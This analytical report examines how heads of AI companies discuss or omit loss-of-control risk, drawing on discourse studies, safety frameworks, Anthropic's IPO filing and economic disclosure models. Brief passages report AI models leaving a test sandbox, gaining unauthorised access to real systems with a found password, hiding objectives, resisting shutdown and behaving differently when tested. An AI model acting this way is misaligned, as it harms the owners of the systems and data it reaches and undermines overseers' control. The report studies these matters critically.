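In Pérez-Urbina's worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that treat technology as the driver of progress (weight 2) and four that put efficiency first (weight 1). That is three and two sentences per 1,000 words, which score 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. Responses to concerns add 2, for a pro total of 10. The anti total is 5, so adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and balance is 5 ÷ (10 + 5) = 0.33. Balance runs from 0, when all the points are on one side, to 0.5, when the sides are equal. This text favours the doctrine but gives a fair amount of space to the other side.

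### What Pérez-Urbina found

The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the authors varied a lot. Both of Andreessen's texts were strongly and one-sidedly in favour of it. Amodei's remarks at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, about Anthropic's policy for managing the risks of its models, leaned furthest in the other direction. A 2022 book chapter by Taneja and a co-author was perfectly balanced.

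In ten of the 14 texts, the author promised a near-utopian future and also presented technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. In *The Intelligence Age*, for example, Altman promised unimaginable shared prosperity, then summed up human history as thousands of years of discovery that led to computer chips and AI. A reader who accepts both that AI is coming anyway and that it will be wonderful has little reason to ask whether anyone should build it.

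Admitting a risk was the most common response to concerns, but no author responded only with admissions. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* was the only text that conceded no concern. It did address other people's concerns, and it contained more dismissals than any other text in the study. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) analysed the manifesto as their example of accelerationism, the view that AI development should go as fast as possible, and found that Andreessen often dismissed critics as "Luddites" or "communists".

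Five of the seven authors moved towards the doctrine between their two texts, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Pichai went from a balanced 2020 article about why AI needs regulation to a strongly favourable 2025 post, while Suleyman moved in the opposite direction.

### Problems with the study

The evidence for a change over time is weak. If each author had been equally likely to move in either direction, five or more of the seven would have moved towards the doctrine about 23% of the time. Pérez-Urbina also warns that differences between an author's texts may reflect the occasion and not a change of mind. Amodei's first text, for example, was about a safety policy, and his second was the essay on benefits. Altman's two texts appeared only two months apart. The study also notes that four of the five texts that did most to play down concerns appeared after the launch of ChatGPT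 in late 2022. However, ten of all 14 texts did too, so one would expect three or four of the five by chance.

Pérez-Urbina chose the weights, and the scores depend on them. In the worked example, giving the sentences about progress a weight of 1 instead of 2 would cut adherence from 5 to 2 and raise balance from 0.33 to 0.42. Pérez-Urbina explains the choice, which gives more weight to core beliefs and to forceful rejections of other views, and presents the scores only as a guide to closer reading. The study reports no second coder, so there is no estimate of how often another reader would have applied the same labels.

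A more serious problem here is that the scoring treats technical remedies as support for techno-supremacy. Suppose an executive writes one sentence admitting that a superintelligent system might be misaligned and another proposing research to prevent it. The admission earns one anti point and the research two pro points (before the adjustment for length), so the executive ends up closer to techno-supremacy than if they had not raised the subject. Proposing a law instead would have earned three anti points. This scoring makes sense for a problem like unequal schooling, where Pérez-Urbina worries that people will propose laptops as the solution, but much less sense for alignment, which is at least partly a technical problem.

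The finding about 13 of 14 texts has the same weakness. The pattern fits both Amodei's summit remarks, which are about a policy for managing risk, and Altman's essay, which gives risk very little space, so it can't be used to tell a serious answer from a brush-off. Almost anyone who writes to persuade would probably fit it too, since people who raise a problem usually go on to say what should happen next. To show that AI executives do this unusually often, Pérez-Urbina would have needed a comparison group, such as critics of AI or executives in another industry.

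The corpus also leaves out speech and short texts, which affects the picture of what executives admit. Pérez-Urbina points out that 18 of the 19 people did not sign a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI, and takes this as a sign that they disagreed with the safety-first view of the time. But Amadori and colleagues record that in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all among the 19, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That statement is a single sentence, too short for the corpus. Demis Hassabis, who signed it, is not in the corpus at all because Pérez-Urbina found no eligible text by him.

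### From silence to brief acknowledgement

Despite these problems, the study makes it hard to claim that AI executives never talk about risk. Of its 14 texts, 13 discuss it, and the other is openly hostile to the subject. But an executive can admit several risks and still leave out loss of control. *The Intelligence Age*, one of the 13, names no problem of control.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) coded 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 AI risks, including misalignment. A language model labelled the passages, and people checked the results. Of the 100 largest companies, 68 acknowledged at least one AI risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment. Thirteen of the 100 develop general-purpose AI, and of those, eleven mentioned discrimination and two mentioned misalignment.

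These documents are mostly annual reports and policy statements, so the figures can't be applied directly to leaders' speeches. The sample also excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not publicly traded. Still, a count of "any risk" would have made the sampled companies look far more open about misalignment than they were.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, proposes a test of whether a leader's mention of loss of control affects the rest of the text. An admission passes if it narrows the claims that follow, brings in real alternatives, or still affects the argument at the end. Otherwise it is what Barkett calls a "qualified acknowledgment", a risk that the writer concedes and then absorbs into the optimistic case. Barkett's clearest example is again from *The Intelligence Age*, where Altman followed a brief concession about risk by writing that "the upside is so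 tremendous" that people owe it to themselves to deal with the risks.

Barkett's test is stricter than counting mentions, and it distinguishes between the leaders' statements fairly well. Eddie Wu's question about how people will coexist with superintelligence fails because nothing else in the speech depends on it. Altman and Brockman's post of November 2026 passes because their admission that people might lose control leads them to propose limits on AI's capability.

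Pérez-Urbina calls the combination of an admission and a technical fix "particularly insidious" because frequent repetition makes technology seem the natural answer to the harm it causes. The combination may have that effect, but the study did not measure it. Nor does the combination show that the executives are insincere. According to Amadori and colleagues, many heads of leading AI companies agree that an unaligned superintelligence would escape human control but expect someone to solve the problem in time. A person who believed that would naturally follow an admission with a reassurance.

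### What leaders say when someone asks

An interviewer can bring up loss of control even if the executive would rather avoid it, whereas executives choose the subjects of their own essays. The journalist Garrison Lovely compiled statements about existential risk by the leaders of large technology companies, and some by Altman and Amodei, the latest from December 2024. At first the quotations seem to divide by type of company, with the heads of specialised AI labs warning of disaster and most leaders of the larger firms playing down the risk.

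In January 2023, Altman was asked for the worst case and answered, "Lights out for all of us." Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and compared it to worrying about plane crashes in the 1800s. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, because "All it's doing is processing data."

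The division is not clear-cut. In February 2023 Satya Nadella said that runaway AI would be "a real problem" and that companies should start with uses in which people are unquestionably in charge. Four months later, asked about superintelligence, he said he was focused on the benefits and "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Lovely also argues that Altman and Amodei softened their language as their companies grew. In late 2024 a Fox News interviewer asked Altman what would happen if the tool decided to take over. He replied that society was already good at working with tools and institutions far more capable than any one person. That answer avoids the question, since institutions are made of people and a superintelligent system would not be. Altman and Amodei have both since written much blunter texts.

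One exchange in the compilation shows how a reporter can narrow an executive's admission for the audience. On *60 Minutes* in April 2023, Pichai said the downside of AI was that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The reporter then explained in a voice-over that this meant control "when it comes to disinformation and generating fake images". Pichai may have meant that, but his wording was much broader. A coder working from the transcript would record an acknowledgement of loss of control, while many viewers probably heard a warning about fake pictures.

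Lovely collected statements about existential risk and did not code them by any rule, so the compilation can't show how often leaders say nothing about it. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, for example, appears only in a note that he seems to have made no public statement on the subject. Lovely began the collection after writing about the claim that large technology companies were behind the "doomsday" narrative. Quotations in which their leaders dismiss the danger are evidence against that claim, which gives some reason to wonder whether the selection favored them.

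*Why They Disagree* (2025) studies speech more systematically, using an algorithm to extract arguments about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It treats existential risk as a separate topic. But it groups the material by argument, to find where optimists and pessimists disagree, so it does not show which speakers left existential risk out.

### The opposite complaint

Some critics think that AI companies talk about catastrophe too much. In *Catastrophic Yet Beneficial*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Molina Avila (2025) argues that OpenAI stressed future threats in 2023 and 2024 and drew attention away from present harms such as bias, disinformation and lost jobs. Molina Avila analyzed Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, two interviews and the safety pages of OpenAI's website. OpenAI warned on one of those pages that superintelligence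 could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", right after promising help with many of the world's most important problems. Molina Avila argues that this pairing makes the company look responsible and its work seem necessary. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, also argues that the company's executives emphasized catastrophic risks and deflected attention from nearer ones.

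The dissertation is good evidence that OpenAI discussed loss of control plainly on its own website, but weaker evidence that the company neglected present harms. Molina Avila found the interviews by searching for "OpenAI on risks" and took the web pages from the safety section, where readers would expect to find the gravest dangers. The published list of codes has an entry for future scenarios, with 54 passages, but no separate entry for present harms, so the central comparison is based on Molina Avila's reading rather than a count.

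Molina Avila's complaint and the charge of silence can both be fair, because they concern different texts. OpenAI's safety pages mentioned extinction in June 2024, and three months later Altman published an essay on superintelligence that did not.

### How far discourse analysis can go

Pérez-Urbina and Barkett disagree about Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Pérez-Urbina classes it as "benign techno-optimism", a hopeful view tempered by non-technical remedies and by doubts that technology inevitably brings progress. Barkett thinks that the essay does present progress as inevitable and that its cautions do nothing to restrain its claims. Part of the evidence is Amodei's statement that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Readers can take that qualification as real or token. Coding rules would make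 each reader more consistent, but they wouldn't settle which reading is right.

Molina Avila acknowledges that flexible methods can lead to different conclusions from the same data and that such studies should not be generalised to a wider population. Pérez-Urbina and Barkett both say their work makes no claim about audiences, and experiments are better suited to studying them.

The studies also provide little evidence on differences between countries. Pérez-Urbina leaves companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral to future research. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a comparison of AI policy documents in which the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but it covers governments rather than executives. Saeri and colleagues include Alibaba and Tencent, but they coded company documents and compared them by sector and by role in the AI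 industry, not by country. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* has a section on public messaging, and outside reviewers grade nine companies for the index, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). However, the reviewers grade companies rather than code their leaders' statements, and the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk.

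None of these works applies a single coding scheme to speeches by company leaders in several countries. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the body of large-scale research on AI discourse in general as still relatively small. A cross-country study would need a separate code for loss of control, at least two coders, and full speeches in their original languages, since translations can omit material, as one English version of Wu's 2025 keynote did.

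## What the same companies write in safety documents and investor filings

Leaders could be excused for leaving out the control problem if they had never heard of it. Comparing what a company tells different readers is one way to test that excuse. If its technical or legal documents name loss of control and its chief executive's pitch does not, the company knew about the problem and the executive very probably did too. The omission could still have other explanations, such as salesmanship or a sincere belief that someone will solve the problem.

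### The ExxonMobil study

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, used this method to ask whether the oil company had misled the public. They collected 187 documents, including 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements written like opinion pieces) from *The New York Times*. They labelled each document according to whether it acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and that people were causing it. One of them labelled every document, and both separately labelled a random 36 as a check, agreeing on the overall label 89% of the time. They treated doubt as reasonable until the UN's climate panel first reached each conclusion, in 1990 that warming was real and in 1995 that people were causing it.

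| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming (share of those taking a position) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had contributed to climate science while misleading the public about it. They also found that the company discussed the risk of "stranded assets" (fossil fuel holdings that could lose their value) in 24 documents, but never in the advertorials.

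The figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for early doubt. Without that allowance, only 17% acknowledged human-caused warming outright, and 61% mixed acknowledgement with doubt. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, and the study's examples include a 1979 Exxon memo and a 1997 Mobil advertorial, so part of the contrast is between companies rather than audiences. V. Swarup published a critical comment on the study, and Supran and Oreskes (2020) responded in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*.

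The method works for AI companies, but the accusation is harder to make against them. ExxonMobil's advertorials cast doubt on something scientists had established, whereas experts disagree about whether people will lose control of superintelligence. There is no date comparable to 1995 after which an AI executive's doubt becomes unreasonable, and an executive who leaves the subject out has not denied anything. AI companies also publish their safety documents on their own websites, while journalists first revealed ExxonMobil's internal documents. Anyone can therefore compare an AI company's documents with its leader's speech, although few people at a product launch will have read the documents.

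### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company lists the dangerous capabilities it watches for and says how it will respond to them. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. The first two are mainly about misuse, while OpenAI warns that the third could make human control harder. Even in this document, OpenAI names a benefit of each capability before its danger, and it presents self-improvement first as a way to get helpful capabilities sooner.

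OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives loss of control its own heading, next to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. The European Union's Code of Practice tells companies to assess the same four risks, so OpenAI may have included the heading mainly to comply. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, is better evidence of what the company knew. It came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour that OpenAI had seen in its models over the previous six months.

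Some of that behaviour may well have come after OpenAI published its June 2026 statement, which had a single sentence on alignment and control. But by then the company had been tracking self-improvement for over a year, and Sam Altman had written about the underlying problem in 2015, so ignorance is not a plausible explanation for what he left out.

A safety framework is weaker evidence of how a company will behave, because the company can revise it. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its model Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. A company can have good reasons to revise its rules then, but it can also loosen them just when they start to matter.

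Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is more direct. The first danger it considers under the heading of autonomy is sabotage by the company's own models. It finds limited misalignment in them that depends on context, but no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The technical staff were writing about the same problem as the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose essay *The Adolescence of Technology* came out a month earlier and scores 3 on this report's scale.

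Google is the closest parallel to ExxonMobil. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind updated its safety framework in February and September 2025 to cover more extreme risks, such as "rogue AI". Also in February 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the AI summit in Paris that "The biggest risk could be missing out." Two years earlier, he had already said on television that humanity might lose control of the technology. But one line from a speech is weak evidence, and speakers are likely to make such remarks at a summit where governments discuss investment.

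### The Future of Life Institute's indicator

The remark by Pichai comes from an indicator in which the Future of Life Institute describes how openly companies and their leaders discuss extreme risks. This was the position in November 2025, with some entries carried over from that summer:

| Company | The company's own communications | Its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regularly | Regularly |
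| OpenAI | Sometimes | Sometimes, and more optimistically than before |
| Google DeepMind | Rarely | DeepMind's regularly, Google's not |
| Meta | Rarely | Rarely |
| xAI | Not at all | Elon Musk has warned since 2014 |
| DeepSeek | Researchers and policy staff increasingly | Not at all |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not at all | Increasingly |
| Alibaba Cloud | Rarely | Rarely |

The leaders of xAI and Zhipu were more open than their companies, the reverse of what critics of the benefit-only pitch would expect. Musk said in 2025 that in the long term AI would be in charge, "not humans". Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Zhang expected AI to remain far behind people in most respects in 2030.

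The indicator's entry on Mark Zuckerberg helps explain the vague "novel safety concerns" in his 2025 manifesto. In a podcast interview the year before, he called AI deception one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said Meta concentrated on the risks it could already see, so he had evidently heard of the problem and thought it remote. For DeepSeek, the indicator cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so its founder's silence is little evidence of his views.

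The indicator is a useful collection of statements but a poor measure of openness about loss of control. The institute campaigns on extreme risks, and Zhang signed the institute's own statement, so a leader gets credit for agreeing with the organisation doing the assessing. The entries are selected quotations rather than a count of statements, and they mix loss of control with other dangers. For example, the evidence for Amodei's openness includes warnings about biological weapons and the loss of office jobs.

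### A governance researcher at Alibaba

In his speeches for Alibaba, Eddie Wu says so little about control that the company's other statements are especially useful. Fu Hongyu directs the AI governance centre at Alibaba's research institute and leads research for the group's technology ethics committee. On 25 July 2026, reporters in Chengdu raised with Fu the case of an OpenAI model that had searched for security weaknesses during a test.

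According to *National Business Daily*, Fu said that the model's autonomous behaviour outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) had exposed an imbalance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. Fu proposed strengthening the defenders by using AI to protect infrastructure, and said Chinese open models showed promise for this. In Entman's terms, the problem is weak defences and the remedy is more AI. The account omits why the model left its sandbox and how developers could keep the next one inside. But Fu also called for safety measures at every stage from training data to deployment, and compared governance to fastening the seat belt in a speeding car.

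Wu spoke in Hangzhou two months later and, in the published accounts, did not mention control. By then Fu, who had a senior role in AI governance at Alibaba, had publicly discussed a model that escaped its limits, so the company must have known that this can happen. But Fu treated the escape as a security problem. People at Alibaba could know the facts without seeing the incident as an early sign that a superintelligent system might be uncontrollable, and the interview doesn't show what Wu thought of it.

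### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The statement must list the material "risk factors", meaning the things that could lose investors money and that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the statement left out a material fact it should have contained, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The chief executive has to sign the statement, and would then find it hard to claim not to know what is in it.

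Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Systems with misaligned or self-preserving behaviour could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. If they were misaligned, they might end up "operating outside of our intended controls". The models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

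These clauses cover most of the reasons why control could fail. The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, describes an earlier draft that included attempts to resist shutdown and conceded that models' awareness of being tested significantly limits what the tests can establish. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds a warning that the company's models may advance faster than its safety measures, partly because its success depends on having the best models.

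The founders' letter in the same filing uses softer language. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the founders as writing that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good". Taken alone, that sentence is about misuse, and the letter's reference to avoiding AI's "dangers" could include anything. An investor who read only those lines would learn much less about loss of control than one who also read the risk factors.

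Mills called the risk factors the wildest in the history of such filings. But the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who read the relevant parts closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business matter and played down the danger "quite a lot". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild for a company whose safety researcher Evan Hubinger publicly put the chance of AI killing humans within a decade at more than 10%. The filing also presents existential risk partly as a concern that people have, including some "within our organization", which commits the company to less than stating its own view would.

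Amodei has been less direct on television. Nate Soares, a critic of Anthropic, describes a September 2026 interview in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). By his account, when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei responded by talking about what a departing researcher had really meant. An essay, a filing and an interview from the same year gave three different impressions of how worried Amodei was.

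### Why a risk factor is weak evidence of belief

Lawyers have good reason to list even risks that management considers unlikely, because adding a risk to a prospectus costs a company very little and omitting one that later materialises could be expensive. The resulting lists tend to be long and repetitive. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the IPO scholar Jay Ritter pointed out that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Before Anthropic filed, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied such disclosures with a clause offering "no guarantee" that a company's products would not cause the collapse of civilisation.

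The length of a company's risk disclosures is weak evidence of what it believes. Ortutay contrasts Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors with the 38 in the filing of SpaceX, which owns xAI, but Musk has warned of human extinction for years. The word counts published with Mills's article are 69,800 for Anthropic, 15,600 for Meta and 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has no comparable reputation for fearing its own product.

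Anthropic also had a particular legal reason to mention extinction. The State of AI, a news site, argued that if the company played down the danger, a current researcher would be on record contradicting its filing. The site predicted that the lawyers would describe catastrophe in more familiar business terms. They did so only in part. The filing openly mentions existential risk, but several of its warnings are ultimately about harm to the company and its shareholders. For example, it warns that a serious incident with any developer's AI could lead to public backlash and new regulation that "could adversely affect our business".

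Specific facts are better evidence than general warnings because they aren't boilerplate. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. The disclosure shows that the company's leaders knew their models could act outside the intended limits, but not that they expect a superintelligent model to do the same and get away with it.

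A filing that doesn't mention a risk is also hard to interpret. American listed companies must include risk factors in their annual reports, yet few of the large AI developers that Saeri and colleagues studied mentioned misalignment in such documents. Lawyers at a company that earns most of its money from advertising or office software may have judged that misalignment was not material to its shareholders, whatever its engineers thought.

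## Explanations for leaving loss of control out

The heads of large AI companies almost certainly know about the control problem, because their own staff write about it. But they might promise superintelligence without mentioning the problem for at least five other reasons. They may not believe in the risk, may want to please investors and customers, may be wary of governments or of lawsuits, or may just be following the conventions of a product launch. Economists have studied a similar question, when a seller gains by withholding information, and found that in the simplest case the seller never does.

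### When silence backfires

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may stay silent but may not lie. Buyers should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples in the box would have gained by mentioning them. For the same reason, they should take "at least six" on a label to mean exactly six. The seller can foresee this and might as well disclose the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result, in which buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

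Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, the rest average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 does better by revealing theirs too. The average of those who still haven't then falls to 2.45, which leads more students to reveal their grades, and so on down to the bottom.

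If every AI company could prove, at no cost, how likely people were to lose control of its superintelligence, the safest company would publish its figure and the next safest would follow. Listeners would assume the worst of any company that didn't publish one, so a leader would gain nothing by leaving the subject out.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt their company's earnings. In Dye's model, which Smith's lecture sets out, some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

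To see how well they can hide, let each company's risk be a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Half of the companies hold evidence of their own figure and can publish it. The other half have no evidence and say nothing. Listeners know these proportions, but they can't tell why any particular company is silent. A company with evidence publishes its figure if that is lower than the risk listeners infer from silence. Call the cut-off t. The silent companies then consist of:

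- the half with no evidence, whose average risk is 0.5
- those with evidence above t, who make up 0.5(1 − t) of all companies and have an average risk of (1 + t)/2

Listeners judge a silent company by the average of this whole group. At the cut-off a company does equally well either way, so the average must equal t:

t = [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5(1 − t)(1 + t)/2] ÷ [0.5 + 0.5(1 − t)]

This simplifies to t² − 4t + 2 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Companies with evidence of a risk above 0.586 therefore stay silent, and listeners infer a risk of 0.586 from silence. Listeners thus underestimate the risk of a company that knows its risk is 0.9, and they think companies with no evidence are somewhat more dangerous than they are on average. The range of risks that companies conceal shrinks as more of them hold evidence. If nine companies in ten held evidence, the cut-off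 would rise to 0.76.

People can also stay silent because disclosure would harm them. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) combine this explanation with a lack of information. Each manager in their model faces a disclosure cost that outsiders can't see, and having no information counts as an infinite cost. The cost may come from regulators, competitors or the courts. They also found that companies' earnings forecasts contain a lot of bad news, which the classic models can't explain. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear a lawsuit if they withhold bad news. So it isn't especially strange for someone like Dario Amodei to volunteer that his product might be dangerous.

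These models fit AI risk poorly, mainly because hardly anyone can verify the risk. Grossman's argument about apples applies to claims that a buyer can easily check after the sale, and he contrasts them with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our superintelligence will stay under control" is much more like the doctor's claim, and the system doesn't exist yet. The leaders may not know the risk either, given that expert estimates of the chance of extinction run from 0 to 50%. If no company had evidence, listeners could infer nothing from a company's silence. The models also depend on listeners noticing what a speaker leaves out, which experiments can test.

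The theory works better for narrower facts, such as whether one of a company's models broke out of a test environment, which the company can prove. If it hid an escape and people later found out, they would have good reason to suspect that there had been others.

The models are still useful for sorting explanations of why leaders leave out the larger risk, loss of control. Speaking about it may harm them with investors, governments or courts. A leader who doesn't believe in the risk sees nothing to disclose, and nobody expects the subject to come up at a product launch.

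| Explanation | Why the leader leaves the problem out | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere disbelief | Thinks loss of control unlikely, or expects someone to prevent it | The same view in every setting, including private ones |
| Investors and customers | Fears for the share price or for sales | Silence when selling, more openness elsewhere |
| Politics | Fears punishment or regulation | Changes when the government's attitude changes |
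| Law | Fears that lawyers will use the words | Changes after lawsuits, and caution about whatever is actionable |
| Keynote conventions | Is there to present products | More openness from the same person in essays and interviews |

### Sincere disbelief

A leader who thinks superintelligence will be easy to control has little reason to mention loss of control. That view is not fringe, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, describe the idea that AI could escape human control as highly contested.

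*Why They Disagree*, the study of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree mostly about causes and forecasts. It extracted 209 conclusions about the risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The researchers used language models to pair optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones from other speakers and trace each contradiction to the premise behind it. About 40% of these root disagreements concerned causes, such as whether many well-behaved AI systems could make one system's failure recoverable. Another 26% concerned forecasts, such as whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up. Present facts accounted for 19% and values for 11%. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects gradual progress with time for countermeasures,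 while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible.

So a leader could accept the critics' facts and share their values but still expect things to turn out well. However, one of the main optimistic arguments, which ten speakers made, is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and a leader who promises superintelligence soon can't easily use it. Such a leader would need a different reason for confidence, for example that people design AI, so it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. Neither Eddie Wu's 2025 keynote nor Mark Zuckerberg's manifesto gives such a reason. That doesn't prove insincerity, because people often leave out what seems obvious to them. The researchers had to infer about a third of the causal premises in the podcast arguments.

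The study covers what speakers argued, not their private reasons. It shows that sincere disbelief is possible, but not how common it is among company leaders.

There is a little evidence about what leaders say in private. Garrison Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete, retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. At a meeting in 2014, Zuckerberg asked Elon Musk to tone down his warnings because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. Zuckerberg has dismissed the risk in public for years, so he probably means it, but the story suggests that he also had a political reason to want less talk of it. Lovely also cites reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page thinks AI might end humanity and regards it as the next step in evolution. If the reports are right, someone can believe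 in the risk and still not see it as a problem worth mentioning.

### Investors and customers

Introducing Afra's article on Wu's keynote, the editor of the newsletter ChinaTalk wrote that Wu had seemed sincere but that money probably explained more. Alibaba's share price had jumped on the growth of its cloud business and its plan to spend about $50 billion on AI over three years. Much of the keynote supports this reading. Wu presented Alibaba Cloud as the "Android of the AI age" and called tokens, the units of text that a model processes, the new electricity. A company that sells computing power benefits if its audience believes that superintelligence is coming and will need a lot of computing power.

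That explains why Wu promised superintelligence, but it explains his near-silence about control only if the subject would have put investors off. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) suggests that it might not have. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings agency S&P, said that investors didn't care about an AI apocalypse and that the question doesn't necessarily come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even help AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. But the investor Paul Kedrosky said that some of his peers worried that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a share of a company. These few remarks about American companies, made a year after Wu's speech, can't settle how Alibaba's shareholders would have reacted, but they cast doubt on the assumption that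 mentioning loss of control always puts investors off.

Leaders may leave out loss of control to avoid frightening customers. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that describing AI as dangerous helps with fundraising, because it implies that only a few companies can build it safely, but makes a poor pitch to consumers. It cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. If so, leaders should talk about loss of control less at customer events than with investors. Wu's keynote, given mainly to developers and customers, fits this pattern, as does Anthropic's prospectus, although the law would have required the prospectus to include risk factors anyway.

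### Governments

After Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's regulatory system in a 2020 speech, the authorities stopped the record stock market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate. Afra describes what followed as a long silence. Regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion, and the head of the delivery company Meituan got into trouble after posting a Tang dynasty poem that readers took as criticism of the state. Many founders became afraid of saying the wrong thing in public, and large companies stopped describing grand visions of the future.

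Fear of that kind would have kept Wu from talking about superintelligence at all. By September 2025 he evidently felt free to talk about it, but he may still have thought it unwise to describe a danger the state had not asked him to discuss. Discussing such dangers was not forbidden in China, since Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed a statement calling for a conditional ban on superintelligence, and contributors from Alibaba Cloud worked on a report that listed loss of control among catastrophic risks. But the head of a company that the state had already punished might reasonably be more careful than most.

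Wu's World Internet Conference speech six weeks later is the clearest sign that he adapted to a political setting. He relied on a State Council plan and, at least in the edited transcript, left out his earlier question about coexistence.

The US federal government's priorities changed in 2025. President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January, and in February Vice President JD Vance told the summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. At the same summit, Sundar Pichai said the biggest risk could be missing out. Warnings could also attract hostility. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), David Sacks, who had been the administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring in regulation that would hurt its competitors. The accusation spread through the administration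 and the industry.

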